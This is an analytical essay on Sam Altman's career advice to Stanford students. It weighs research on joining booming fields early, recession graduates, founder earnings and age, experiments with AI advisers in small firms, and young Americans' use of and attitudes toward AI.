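None of the three schools' industry tables lists AI companies separately, but the Stanford figures put a rough upper limit on most hiring by such companies. Enterprise technology, where the school saw the AI surge, accounted for 19% of jobs in 2025. That is about 41 people, or a tenth of the class, and some of them surely joined companies that have little to do with AI. The number has probably grown since. Stanford GSB says AI also drove growth in technology internships for the Class of 2026, though finance still came first.

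So AI is fashionable among these students but isn't their usual choice, and many other young people can't get jobs in it. Researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD found that startups built around AI do 15% less entry-level hiring than comparable startups (Stan, 2026, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*). These startups also prefer people with top degrees, according to *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men* (Burleigh, 2026). Such hiring favors a Stanford MBA with five years of experience over a 22-year-old with none.

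Joining an AI company is also different from trying something few others are trying. The AI jobs Stanford lists are in product management, sales and customer support. Someone who joins OpenAI's sales team in 2028 will get a salary, a famous employer on their résumé and many colleagues with the same degree. It could be an excellent job, but it is more like the Goldman Sachs internship Altman turned down than the company he founded.

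Altman told a Stanford class that something counts as new if perhaps four companies are working on it. A student could meet that standard by building AI tools for an industry everyone else has ignored, or by buying a small roofing supplier and reorganizing it around AI. Stanford GSB's *Entrepreneurship for MBA Graduates* counts people who are looking for a company to buy as entrepreneurs, and only 42% of the entrepreneurs in the Class of 2025 started technology ventures. But Darden reports growing interest among its students in buying small companies, so even that option is becoming more popular.

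Most bad ideas attract few people, so a field's unpopularity is not enough reason to choose it. A student would do better to look for a field where the number of customers is growing faster than the number of people trying to serve them. AI could be such a field even at the height of its popularity.

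## Whether entering a new field early pays

Altman told the students that talented newcomers do relatively well "when the ground is shaking the most". Testing that claim requires following people for 10 or 20 years, because a first salary is a poor guide to a whole career. Economists have done this for Stanford MBAs who went to Wall Street, French graduates who joined the dot-com boom and people who graduated from college during recessions. The MBAs, who had made the conventional choice, did extremely well. The French technical recruits earned more than their peers at first but less later, and the recession graduates lost earnings for about a decade.

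### MBAs who went to Wall Street

Bankers earn more than most people, but that could be because banking attracts people who would earn a lot anywhere. *The Making of an Investment Banker* (Oyer, 2008) separates the effect of the job from that of the person by using a natural experiment, an event that sorts people almost at random. Students enroll in business school without knowing what the stock market will do over the next two years, and if it rises, banks hire more of the class.

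Oyer used surveys from 1996 and 1998 in which Stanford MBAs from the classes of 1960 to 1995 listed their jobs since graduating. About 40% of the alumni answered. He counted investment banking, money management and venture capital as Wall Street jobs.

When stocks returned 20 percentage points more during a class's two years of study, each student's chance of starting on Wall Street rose by about two points, from a base of 14%. In a class of 350, that is seven extra people. The 1987 crash had a larger effect. Of the Stanford MBAs who graduated two years before it, 26% became investment bankers, compared with 17% of those who graduated two years after, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the Draw?*

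The extra recruits make it possible to estimate how much a first job matters:

effect of first job = extra people on Wall Street later ÷ extra people who started there

If seven more people in a class start on Wall Street because the market is rising, and ten years later five more work there than otherwise would, then starting there raises the chance of working there later by 5/7, or about 71 percentage points. Oyer estimated 74 points when he used merger activity, trading volume and market volatility to predict who started on Wall Street, and 68 points when he used the share of Wharton School MBAs who went into banking the same year.

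Stock returns alone gave a much weaker result, 28 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Returns are the best test because they are the hardest of these measures for students to foresee. For students who had worked in finance before their MBA, the estimate from returns was 50 points, which is less likely to be chance. The first job probably shaped the careers of people who already leaned toward finance. For everyone else, the effect could be anything from zero to just as large.

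Oyer also checked whether booms pulled in people who were bad at banking or didn't like it. If so, graduates who started in rising markets should have left sooner than those who started in poor ones, but they were just as likely to stay. He concluded that circumstances determine who becomes an investment banker, and that many of the bankers' classmates could have done the job.

To estimate what a lucky start was worth, he then took the pay that alumni in each line of work reported in the late 1990s, applied it to careers of ten or 20 years and discounted the later income. His main estimate was a gain of $1.5 million to $5 million, but it depends heavily on a few very high earners.

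| Lifetime gain from starting on Wall Street | Compared with consulting | Compared with most other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $1.4–3.1 million | $2.2–5.5 million |
| Median pay | $0.6–1.8 million | $1.3–2.1 million |
| Average pay, without the top 30% of bankers | About zero | $0.7–1.7 million |

Much of the gain may also just compensate bankers for unpleasant work. Bankers six to ten years out of school earned $15,814 a week, while alumni outside banking, consulting and entrepreneurship earned $4,311. Oyer roughly calculates that if the lower-paid job takes 40 hours a week, the difference in pay would compensate someone for working 77 hours in banking.

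These students followed the crowd into an old industry and were paid very well for it, which fits poorly with Altman's advice. Even the classes that arrived just before the 1987 crash remained unusually well represented on Wall Street. But banking was cool while they were at school, not five years earlier, so in one sense they also chose something new. The pay figures also come from the middle of a long rise in stocks, which 1986 graduates could not have counted on.

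For a student in 2026, the finding that people tend to stay in the field where they start is more useful than the dollar amounts, because it weakens the case for working in consulting until a new field is established.

### French graduates in the dot-com boom

The best evidence on entering a field that really was new comes from France. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used payroll records from 1994 to 2015 to follow skilled workers who took their first full-time job by age 30. During the late-1990s boom, the share of them starting in information and communication technology rose from 17% to 31%, while experienced workers hardly moved into the sector. So Altman is right that upheaval can create opportunities for newcomers.

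Hombert and Matray compared people who joined the technology sector between 1998 and 2001 with people of the same age and broad occupation who started elsewhere in the same years. The technology recruits earned about 5% more at first. Their lead disappeared after the bust, and by 2015 they were earning about 6% less. Over 15 years they earned about 4% less in total, a loss of roughly €18,400 after discounting, or about half of a typical first year's salary.

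The researchers looked at people who joined the sector before and after the boom to test two ideas. The boom might have attracted weaker workers, whose shortcomings only showed once employers could be choosy again, or the sector might have paid badly from then on.

| Started work | Pay at entry, compared with other sectors | Pay in 2015, compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | About the same | 6% lower |
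| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the bust | 2% lower | About the same |

The boom attracting weaker recruits is a poor explanation for why workers fell behind, because people who joined before the boom fell just as far behind. A permanent decline in the sector's pay doesn't explain it either, since people who joined after the bust caught up with their peers.

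The remaining explanation, which Hombert and Matray favor, is that the technical skills people learned during the boom soon lost their value. The loss fell on people in science and engineering jobs. Pay for managers and business staff who started in the sector grew about as fast as pay for managers elsewhere. Job losses in the bust explain very little of the relative decline, almost all of which happened while people stayed with the same employer. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found something similar in the United States, where the earnings advantage of an applied science or engineering degree falls by more than half in the first ten years of work.

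The table is evidence against the idea that it pays to be early. The people who joined in the mid-1990s, before the crowd, earned a premium of almost 7% at the peak of the boom but still ended up behind. The graduates of 2003 to 2005 did almost exactly what Altman complains about, choosing what had been cool five years earlier, and suffered no lasting loss of pay. By 2015 they had worked for only ten to 12 years, though, so a gap could have opened later.

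The wage records show no sign that a few recruits got rich while most lost a little, because the loss was at least as large near the top of the wage range as at the bottom. But the records don't include gains from stock options. Hombert and Matray tried adding a share of the firm's profits to employees' earnings, which made little difference, but annual profits are a poor substitute for what someone makes by selling shares in a successful startup. People who moved abroad also drop out of the records, and some of the most successful may have gone to California. So the study, though good evidence about ordinary recruits, is weak evidence about the exceptional ones Altman had in mind.

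Joining a well-funded employer did not protect workers in the French boom. Hombert and Matray report in the latest version of *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026) that investors' money went disproportionately to firms whose workers' productivity later fell most. Heavy funding there was a sign of a worse place to learn, though a graduate choosing between AI companies might easily take a huge funding round as a good sign.

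### Graduating when few firms are hiring

Altman's "time of the greatest change" can also be a time when employers don't want beginners. Research on recessions shows what that costs. In *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, a review of this research, von Wachter (2020) describes the usual method, which compares people who started work in places with different unemployment rates. In simplified form:

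earnings = usual career path + *b* × unemployment at graduation + state + year

The state and year terms account for states that always pay well and for national economic swings. The effect of unemployment, *b*, can differ for each year since graduation, so it shows how much a bad start reduces pay and how long the reduction lasts.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, studied white men who graduated between 1979 and 1989 and found large losses that lasted for the two decades she could follow them. Early figures from her research, reported in Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*, put the loss for each extra percentage point of unemployment at 6–8% in the first year and still 2.5% after 15 years.

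Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found smaller losses in Canada, using records for about 70% of college students over two decades. Graduating in a recession cut earnings by about 9% at first, according to *The Career Effects Of Graduating In A Recession* (2006), a summary from the NBER, an American economics research organization. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrank steadily, the total loss was about 45% of one year's pay, close to what the French technology recruits lost.

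In von Wachter's review, the typical loss for college graduates is closer to the Canadian result. When a recession raises unemployment by four to five percentage points, they earn about 10% less at first, or 2–2.5% less per point, and the loss fades over about a decade. But it can return later. Schwandt and von Wachter (2023) report in *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* that people who start work in a downturn have lower long-term earnings, fewer children and higher death rates in middle age.

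Most of the Canadian graduates recovered by changing employers. Recessions had pushed them into smaller, lower-paying firms, and they moved to better ones as hiring picked up. For a graduate in a weak market, staying in a mediocre first job is therefore a bigger concern than accepting one.

Graduates with the poorest prospects lost perhaps three or four times as much as those with the best, whose losses were small and brief. People who already had two or more years of experience lost very little. On this evidence, people with high potential do "relatively well" in bad times only in that they lose less than others.

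MBA students should be fairly safe from a general hiring slump because they already have several years of work experience. They are more vulnerable to a slump in the industry they want to enter. The graduates in Oyer's study who missed Wall Street tended not to move there later, and for that reason von Wachter treats MBAs as a possible exception to the usual recovery.

The most encouraging result for people who start in bad times is Schoar and Zuo's finding, in *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (2011), that managers who began their careers in recessions became chief executives sooner, though at smaller firms. They also ran their companies more cautiously, borrowing less and spending less on research and equipment. *Recession CEOs Have an Edge* (Schoar and Zuo, 2016) reports that share prices rise when a company appoints one of these managers, which suggests that investors like them.

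This comparison is not a reason to graduate in a recession, because it covers only people who became chief executives and can't show whether a recession improved anyone's odds of becoming one. These managers may also have reached the top sooner only because they started at smaller firms, which have fewer layers to climb. If recessions produce managers who cut costs and avoid research, they seem unlikely to produce the bold founders Altman wants.

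### Fast change with weak hiring

Altman treats technical change and an open job market as if they came together. They did in France in 1999, because technology firms needed far more people than they could find and hired straight from college. In a recession, however, there are few openings and no particular reason for technology to be moving faster.

In 2026, AI is changing quickly and investors are putting a lot of money into it, but the field is not very open to beginners. They are struggling to get hired, and AI startups take on fewer of them than comparable companies do. Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* quotes the Harvard economist Larry Katz as saying that the overall market was not in recession but that "it's clearly feeling like a recession for young college graduates".

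If weak hiring in 2026 hurts beginners as much as two extra percentage points of unemployment would, typical estimates suggest their starting pay will be about 4–5% lower, a moderate loss. A graduate who gets into a booming AI company could make that up immediately if AI companies pay recruits a premium like the one in France, but a graduate who doesn't get in would face the weak market without that premium.

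But those estimates assume that hiring recovers, as it has after past recessions. If firms are holding back because of interest rates or general caution, today's graduates can expect to catch up by changing jobs in a few years. But if AI has permanently reduced the need for juniors, the better employers may never resume hiring them. Nobody has yet settled how much of the weak hiring AI caused, so graduates who start badly can't safely assume they will catch up.

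### How far past booms resemble AI

Early results from AI careers will be hard to interpret. Someone who joined an AI company because of ChatGPT had been there at most four years by the end of 2026. According to *TECH, A PROFESSION WITHOUT A FUTURE?*, an HEC Stories interview with Hombert, the French recruits didn't fall behind until 2005. That was four to seven years after they started. So if people who joined AI companies in 2023 are earning far more than their classmates, Altman, Hombert and Matray would all expect it. Altman's view differs from Hombert and Matray's on what those people will earn in the late 2030s.

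Skills probably lose value at least as fast in AI as they did in the dot-com boom. Someone who spent 2023 learning to prompt GPT-4 may have little use for those techniques with 2026 models. Hombert recommends that students learn the theory behind machine-learning algorithms instead of becoming experts in one piece of software, because the theory changes much more slowly.

The French comparison may also not hold for AI, for a reason that supports Altman's advice. Technology recruits fell behind because people in other sectors had skills that kept their value. If AI also makes an accountant's or a lawyer's training obsolete, those who joined AI companies may lose just as much in absolute terms and still do as well as the accountants and lawyers, or better. The dot-com boom can't show whether this will happen, because websites didn't do the work of the people who stayed out of the sector.

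The warning applies even less to MBA students, who mostly join technology companies as managers or in sales. Hombert says in the interview that people in such jobs escaped the slow wage growth. The French evidence gives an MBA who joins an AI company as a product manager little reason to fear falling behind or to expect a lasting advantage from arriving early.

Shares could change the answer. Someone who owns 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion has $10 million, which would make a 6% wage gap irrelevant. But gains that large go to people who received their shares when the company was worth very little. By the time an AI company recruits at business schools, most of the reward for being early has usually gone to people who joined before it was famous. A graduate who joins at the $1 trillion valuation with $300,000 of shares would make another $300,000 only if the company reached $2 trillion.

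## Whether starting a company is good advice for the young

Altman's advice at Stanford was largely about starting companies. Founders own most of their company while it is still worth almost nothing, unlike people who join a famous AI company late. AI seems to make starting a company cheaper, but the typical founder has earned less than an employee would, and the founders of the fastest-growing companies have mostly been middle-aged.

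### Cheaper for everyone

Altman thinks AI makes it possible to build companies that would have been very hard to build a few years ago. Fore reports that Ohanian told Fortune in 2025 that anyone who had started a company in the previous two years was "at a default advantage", and that hungry new founders were ready to take business from many older companies. Fore says Mark Cuban, an entrepreneur and former investor on the television show Shark Tank, agrees. Cuban argued in 2025 that young people who understand AI could make a living by showing small and medium-sized companies how to use it.

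AI can do much of the bookkeeping, marketing, customer support and compliance work that founders used to hire people for, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*. Some businesses that couldn't have paid those salaries therefore become worth starting. Suppose a business would bring in $150,000 a year. A founder who needs two employees at $60,000 each keeps $30,000. If AI does their work for $10,000, the founder keeps $140,000.

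Nearly 60% of founders who started businesses in 2025 and use Gusto, a payroll service, said they used AI, and half said it made starting cheaper and faster, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The small business boom* (2026). *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) found that startup formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones, and that a growing share of the new companies sold AI products instead of just using AI to cut costs. *AI as “Co-founder”* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI increased the number of small firms in China, especially those started by first-time entrepreneurs.

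But if companies are cheaper to start, there will also be more competitors. Ohanian's advantage is over old companies, and a founder who starts in 2027 will also compete with thousands of others who built with AI from the first day. If an app that cost $200,000 to build now costs $5,000, building one is no longer much of an achievement. Research described by MIT Sloan found that developers released more apps once AI coding tools became generally available, but downloads and reviews didn't increase, which suggests that many of the additional apps had few or no users. A young founder therefore needs something that AI hasn't made easy to get, such as customers who already trust them.

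### What the 5.7 million applications count

Fore supports the case for founding with the fact that Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start new businesses in 2025, the most on record. The figure is right. The Census Bureau's *Business Applications* first gave 5.62 million, and later revisions raised this to 5.67 million, the total in Founder Reports' *How Many Businesses Are Started Each Year?*

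But an application is only a request for a tax number. Many applicants have a side project or want a company for tax purposes, and some never start trading. To identify the more serious applications, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026) classes them as "high-propensity" if they have features that often lead to a payroll, such as coming from a corporation or from a restaurant. A smaller group of applicants give a planned date for starting to pay wages. The bureau also counts how many applications lead to a business that pays employees within a year.

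The table adds up monthly figures from the Census Bureau's *High-Propensity Business Applications*, *Business Applications with Planned Wages* and *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*. The totals for all applications come from Founder Reports.

| | 2005 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 2.49 million | 3.50 million | 5.67 million |
| High-propensity | 1.48 million | 1.32 million | 1.67 million |
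| With planned wages | 882,000 | 479,000 | 503,000 |
| Employers within a year | 430,000 | 281,000 | 295,000 (projected) |
| Employers as a share of applications | 17% | 8% | 5% |

Business applications have more than doubled since 2005, but the number that turn into employers within a year has fallen by almost a third. Some businesses hire later. For applications filed in December 2025, the bureau projected that about a third more would turn into employers within two years than within one, but that the great majority would still have no employees.

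Most of the increase in applications also came before ChatGPT. The annual total rose from 3.50 million in 2019 to 5.39 million in 2021, as people lost jobs or started selling online during the pandemic. The 2025 total was only 5% higher than the 2021 total. *Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites research showing that the pandemic surge led to more workplaces and jobs.

AI is a better explanation for what has happened since. Applications reached 3.23 million in the first half of 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier, according to Business Report's *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs*. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from firms likely to hire have hardly changed. Nearly half of the growth in one-person firms came from industries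 that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. But some of the growth came from tax changes that pushed sellers on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register.

The figures for hiring in 2026 conflict. From January to October, applications with planned wages were 16% lower than in the same months of 2025, yet the bureau's projection of how many applicants would become employers within a year was 17% higher. Because payroll records take years to arrive, the projection comes from a statistical model based on how earlier founders behaved. It could be too optimistic if founders are now using AI in place of their first employees. Or founders may just be slower to commit to a hiring date. Either way, the 5.7 million applications don't show how many people have found a good alternative to a job.

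### The age of successful founders

Altman was about 20 when he co-founded Loopt, and the best-known technology founders were similarly young. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) linked American government records on firms, workers and owners to check whether this is typical. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies were, on average, 45 when they started them. The average was similar in high-technology industries, in startup hubs and among companies that were successfully sold or went public.

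Older founders succeeded more often than younger ones. A 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of the fastest-growing companies. The average age of 45 therefore only partly reflects the age of founders overall, who averaged about 42 in the data.

Part of the difference may come from selection, since a 50-year-old with a mortgage and a good salary probably needs a better idea before quitting than a 22-year-old does. Still, Azoulay and colleagues found that experience in the startup's industry was associated with much higher rates of success. Someone who has spent eight years in freight knows which problems shippers would pay to solve and whom to call about them.

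This can be reconciled with Altman's claim that change favors newcomers. Nobody had 20 years of experience with AI agents in 2026, so a 25-year-old can know as much about the technology as anyone, but is unlikely to know much about an industry such as freight. A founder needs both kinds of knowledge, so an MBA student with five years in an industry is a better candidate than a new college graduate, and a partner from that industry would be very useful to either of them.

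AI could also weaken the link with age. The companies in the study predate ChatGPT, and a young founder can now ask an AI model how freight contracts work. That replaces some of what experience teaches, though AI can't supply a former colleague willing to be the first customer.

### What founders earn

Fast-growing companies are rare, so the earnings of ordinary founders matter more to most people. In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000), the economist Barton Hamilton compared self-employed American men in the 1980s with similar men in jobs. The self-employed earned less at first, and their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median self-employed man earned 35% less than he would have as an employee. Hamilton found that this wasn't because less able workers became self-employed, and concluded that many people accept lower pay to be their own boss.

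The true gap is probably smaller, because self-employed people tend to under-report their income. Hamilton's sample also includes plumbers and shopkeepers, who had little in common with the founders in Altman's audience. But results are even more unequal among software founders, so there is no reason to think the typical one does better.

Gustavo Manso, an economist at Berkeley, argued in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016) that such a comparison misses the value of being able to stop. People who start a business find out whether it works, and can go back to a job if it doesn't. Manso followed a group of Americans over several decades and found that those who had tried self-employment didn't earn less over their careers than similar people who hadn't. Many of the failed attempts were short, and people who soon went back to a job lost little pay.

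Hamilton and Manso can both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a graduate can either take a job at $100,000 a year or start a company and draw $30,000 a year. Over three years, the job pays $300,000, while the company pays $90,000 plus whatever the founder's shares turn out to be worth.

| Result | Chance | Value of shares | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80% | Nothing | $90,000 |
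| Small sale | 15% | $300,000 | $390,000 |
| Good sale | 4% | $2 million | $2.09 million |
| Huge success | 1% | $20 million | $20.09 million |

Weighting each total by its chance gives an average of $415,000, well above the job's $300,000. Yet four founders in five end up $210,000 worse off than if they had taken the job. If the one founder in 100 who makes $20 million also failed, the average would drop to about $215,000.

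An investor who backs 100 such companies can expect a return close to the average, but each founder has only one company. A venture capitalist can therefore be right that founding a company is a good bet on average and still give advice that leaves most of the people who follow it poorer.

Savings change how bad the common result is. Economists often assume that doubling a person's money is worth the same to them whatever they start with, so that losing $50,000 hurts someone with $100,000 far more than a millionaire. On this assumption, the guaranteed income *G* that would be exactly as attractive as founding the company satisfies

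log(savings + *G*) = average of log(savings + total)

The table gives *G* for two founders and two ways of failing. In the first, the founder continues for all three years. In the second, the founder sees after one year that the company won't work and takes the $100,000 job for the other two, which brings the three-year total to $230,000.

| Founder's savings | Stays three years if failing | Leaves after one year if failing |
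|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $145,000 | $289,000 |
| $1 million | $214,000 | $337,000 |

Compared with a guaranteed job that pays $300,000, founding the company is a good choice only for the founder who has $1 million and is willing to quit early if it is failing. For the founder with $50,000, it is a terrible choice if failure takes three years, but about as good as the job if failure takes one. Being able to stop early is worth more to that founder than an extra $950,000 in savings.

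If AI lets someone build a product in a month and find out by the summer that nobody wants it, a failed attempt takes months instead of years. That may be the best argument for Altman's advice. He stressed how much a founder can build, but finding out quickly that an idea is bad could be just as valuable.

The argument also depends on there being a job to go back to. If the founder with $50,000 needs six months to find one, *G* falls from $289,000 to about $240,000. A Stanford MBA who used to work at a consulting firm can probably return to something similar. A 22-year-old whose only experience is a failed startup would be applying for entry-level jobs when firms are hiring fewer beginners.

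Family support works like savings, even if the founder never uses it. A founder with a free room at home can live on $30,000 a year, and one whose parents could cover the rent will be much less afraid of failure. Debt has the opposite effect, since repaying the $150,000 MBA loan described earlier would take about $21,600 of that $30,000 each year.

### Experiments with AI in small firms

Surveys of founders who use AI can't show whether it helps them, because people who adopt new tools quickly may also run better businesses. Two experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning help with AI.

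*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months. The researchers gave half of them WhatsApp access to a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, according to their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

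On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But according to the published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

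An AI adviser might suggest that a shop cut prices, advertise more and add a delivery service. One of these may be right for a busy shop with a good margin, but cutting prices could put a shop that barely covers its costs out of business. The owner has to know which kind of shop they have, and a first-time founder of 22 has had little chance to learn this. Newer models may, however, be better than GPT-4 at warning an owner off a bad idea.

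The more recent experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), is closer to Altman's audience. It involved 515 high-growth startups. About half had launched a product and about a third had revenue, according to Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. All received AI models, credit to spend on them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Startups in the treatment group also learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses in more parts of the business.

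Startups given the extra information found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other startups. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but no more employees than the others.

The gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so a result of 1.9 times doesn't mean that a typical startup almost doubled its revenue. Suppose nine startups earn $10,000 each and one earns $100,000. If only that one grows, to $271,000, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its original level, although the other nine gained nothing. The actual gains were broader than in this example, since more of the treated startups found customers, but they still favored companies that were likely to do very well anyway.

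Because both groups had AI, the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it, which is roughly what Cuban suggested young people should sell. A business selling that knowledge needs little money to start and earns income from the first client. It may not last, because clients will learn to do the work themselves or with an AI model, but it would teach a young person how several companies operate.

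The owners in both experiments had already started their businesses, so the results can't show whether a student with a decent job offer should turn it down. They do suggest that AI widens the gap between strong and weak founders. In the invented example, AI may raise the value of a huge success more than it lowers the 80% chance of failure.

### Survivors and people with "high potential"

Altman left Stanford without a degree, founded a company and became one of the most powerful people in technology. Thousands of others left college to found companies without similar success, and business schools rarely invite them to speak. If 1,000 people make the same bet and ten get rich, all ten can truthfully call it the best decision they ever made, and an audience that hears only from them will think the bet is almost safe.

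Stories about AI companies have the same problem. Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, from his home in 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. PYMNTS reported that in its first full year the company had sales of $401 million and a profit margin of 16.2%, or about $65 million in profit. Medvi shows that such a company is possible, but Americans filed 5.2 million business applications in 2024, and it is hard to name many others that did nearly as well.

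Altman knows more about failure than this objection implies. His startup Loopt was not a great success. Green Dot, a payments company, bought it in 2012 for about $43 million, not much more than investors had put in. Few people have seen more startups fail up close, because he went through Y Combinator as a founder and then ran it for five years, as Sataua (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*.

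That experience makes his advice more reliable than a lottery winner's, but he gained most of it as an investor. Y Combinator owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so a few enormous successes pay for all the failures. The founders it funds are also highly selected. Altman's own company was disappointing, but it greatly helped his career by introducing him to the right people, which an average founder in an average city can't count on.

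Students can partly correct for this by talking to founders who failed. Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier studied the effect of such contact at Harvard Business School in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (2013). Harvard divides each MBA class into sections that take their first-year courses together, and students don't choose their section. Some sections happen to include more people who had founded a company before business school.

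MBA students in sections with more former founders were less likely to start companies after graduating. The whole decline came from companies that would have failed. This is probably because former founders can spot a bad plan and are willing to tell a friend about it. For an MBA student with an idea, a few evenings with such classmates may be more useful than any general advice on whether to found a company.

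Altman's best defense is that he spoke of people with "high potential, drive, ideas", not everyone. The experiments are consistent with the view that AI helps the strongest founders most. A talented Stanford MBA with savings, a useful network and an employer who would take them back can reasonably risk a year on a startup, even if it will probably fail.

"High potential" is hard to recognize until a founder has succeeded. A founder who succeeds must have had it, and one who fails perhaps didn't, so no result could count against the advice. Most Stanford students presumably believe they have high potential. The Kenyan owners who gained from AI had something more concrete, a business that was already doing well. For someone without a business, the nearest equivalent is probably a few customers who have paid for an early version while the founder is still employed or in school.

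The condition also leaves out many capable people. Someone who sends money home every month can't live on $30,000 a year. A foreign graduate who needs an employer to sponsor a visa may have to leave the country if the company fails, or even before it has had time to succeed. And a 22-year-old with no savings or job offers might found a company because there is nothing else to do. That is a much worse starting position than Altman's in 2005, when he could have gone back to Stanford.

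## Whether young people avoid AI, and whether using it helps them

Most young Americans already use AI, although the headlines about Altman's interview presupposed that young people are failing to embrace it. They do like it less than they used to. It is harder to tell whether using it helps them, because it can speed up a beginner's work and also keep the beginner from learning how to do it.

### How many young people use AI

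Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Americans aged 14 to 29, roughly Gen Z. Gallup surveyed 1,572 of them between February 24 and March 4, 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). Asked how often they used AI in their daily lives, about half said at least weekly (22% daily and 29% weekly), and 19% said never. The share using it at least weekly was four percentage points higher than in 2025, K-12 Dive reports, but Gallup treats that as no real change. The lack of growth is a little surprising, because AI models improved greatly over that year.

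The figure was lower in the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025). In November 2025, 35% of its 2,040 respondents aged 18 to 29 said they "regularly use" platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every Sunday uses it weekly but might not say they use it regularly, and Gallup's broader term, "artificial intelligence", could include the AI answers at the top of a web search. Gallup also included schoolchildren, 56% of whom used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of the adults.

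Occasional use is even more common. In a separate Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

None of this helps much in judging MBA students, the people Altman was complaining about. About 1% of the Harvard poll's respondents, some 20 people, were at a business or professional school. College students in general are more comfortable with AI than others their age. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 63% of them trusted it to help with work or school assignments, compared with 52% of all respondents.

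### How they feel about it

Gallup also asked whether AI stirs five different emotions. The table shows the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me …" | Everyone aged 14–29 | Daily users | People who never use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 18 | 38 | 2 |

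Heavy users are much happier with AI than people who avoid it. But people who dislike a product tend not to use it, so using AI might not win over those who avoid it. Among daily users, the share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11.

Most young people who are angry about AI use it anyway. Overall, 31% of the sample is angry. People who never use AI are 19% of the sample, and 59% of them are angry, so they make up about 11 of those 31 percentage points. The other 20 points are people who use AI at least once every few months.

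Young Americans used to worry less about AI than their elders did. In 2024, 39% of Americans under 30 told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 56% of those aged 50 to 64. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the figures at 55% and 47% by June 2026, based on a survey of 3,488 adults of all ages. A headline about young people failing to warm to AI would therefore have been wrong two years earlier, and would still be wrong in much of the world. Optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones, according to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

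### What worries them

Jobs are a large part of young people's concern about AI. In the Pew survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. In the Harvard poll of November 2025, 44% expected AI to take away more opportunities from them than it creates, and 14% expected the opposite. College graduates were no more hopeful than the rest, with 49% expecting a net loss of opportunities and 18% a net gain.

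Harvard polled another 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 from September 30 to October 7, 2026, just before Altman's interview. 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). More named rising prices (79%) and trade wars (68%), as Peck and Talev report in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026). The 64% isn't directly comparable with the results from the year before, when 26% called AI a major threat to their job prospects and 33% a minor one, because the questions were different.

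In an August 2026 poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 24% said they knew someone who had (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). The two figures are consistent. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI and everyone hears about the jobs of ten friends, about 26% will know at least one such person. Some of the friends may also be wrong about the cause, since an employer can blame AI for a layoff it would have made anyway.

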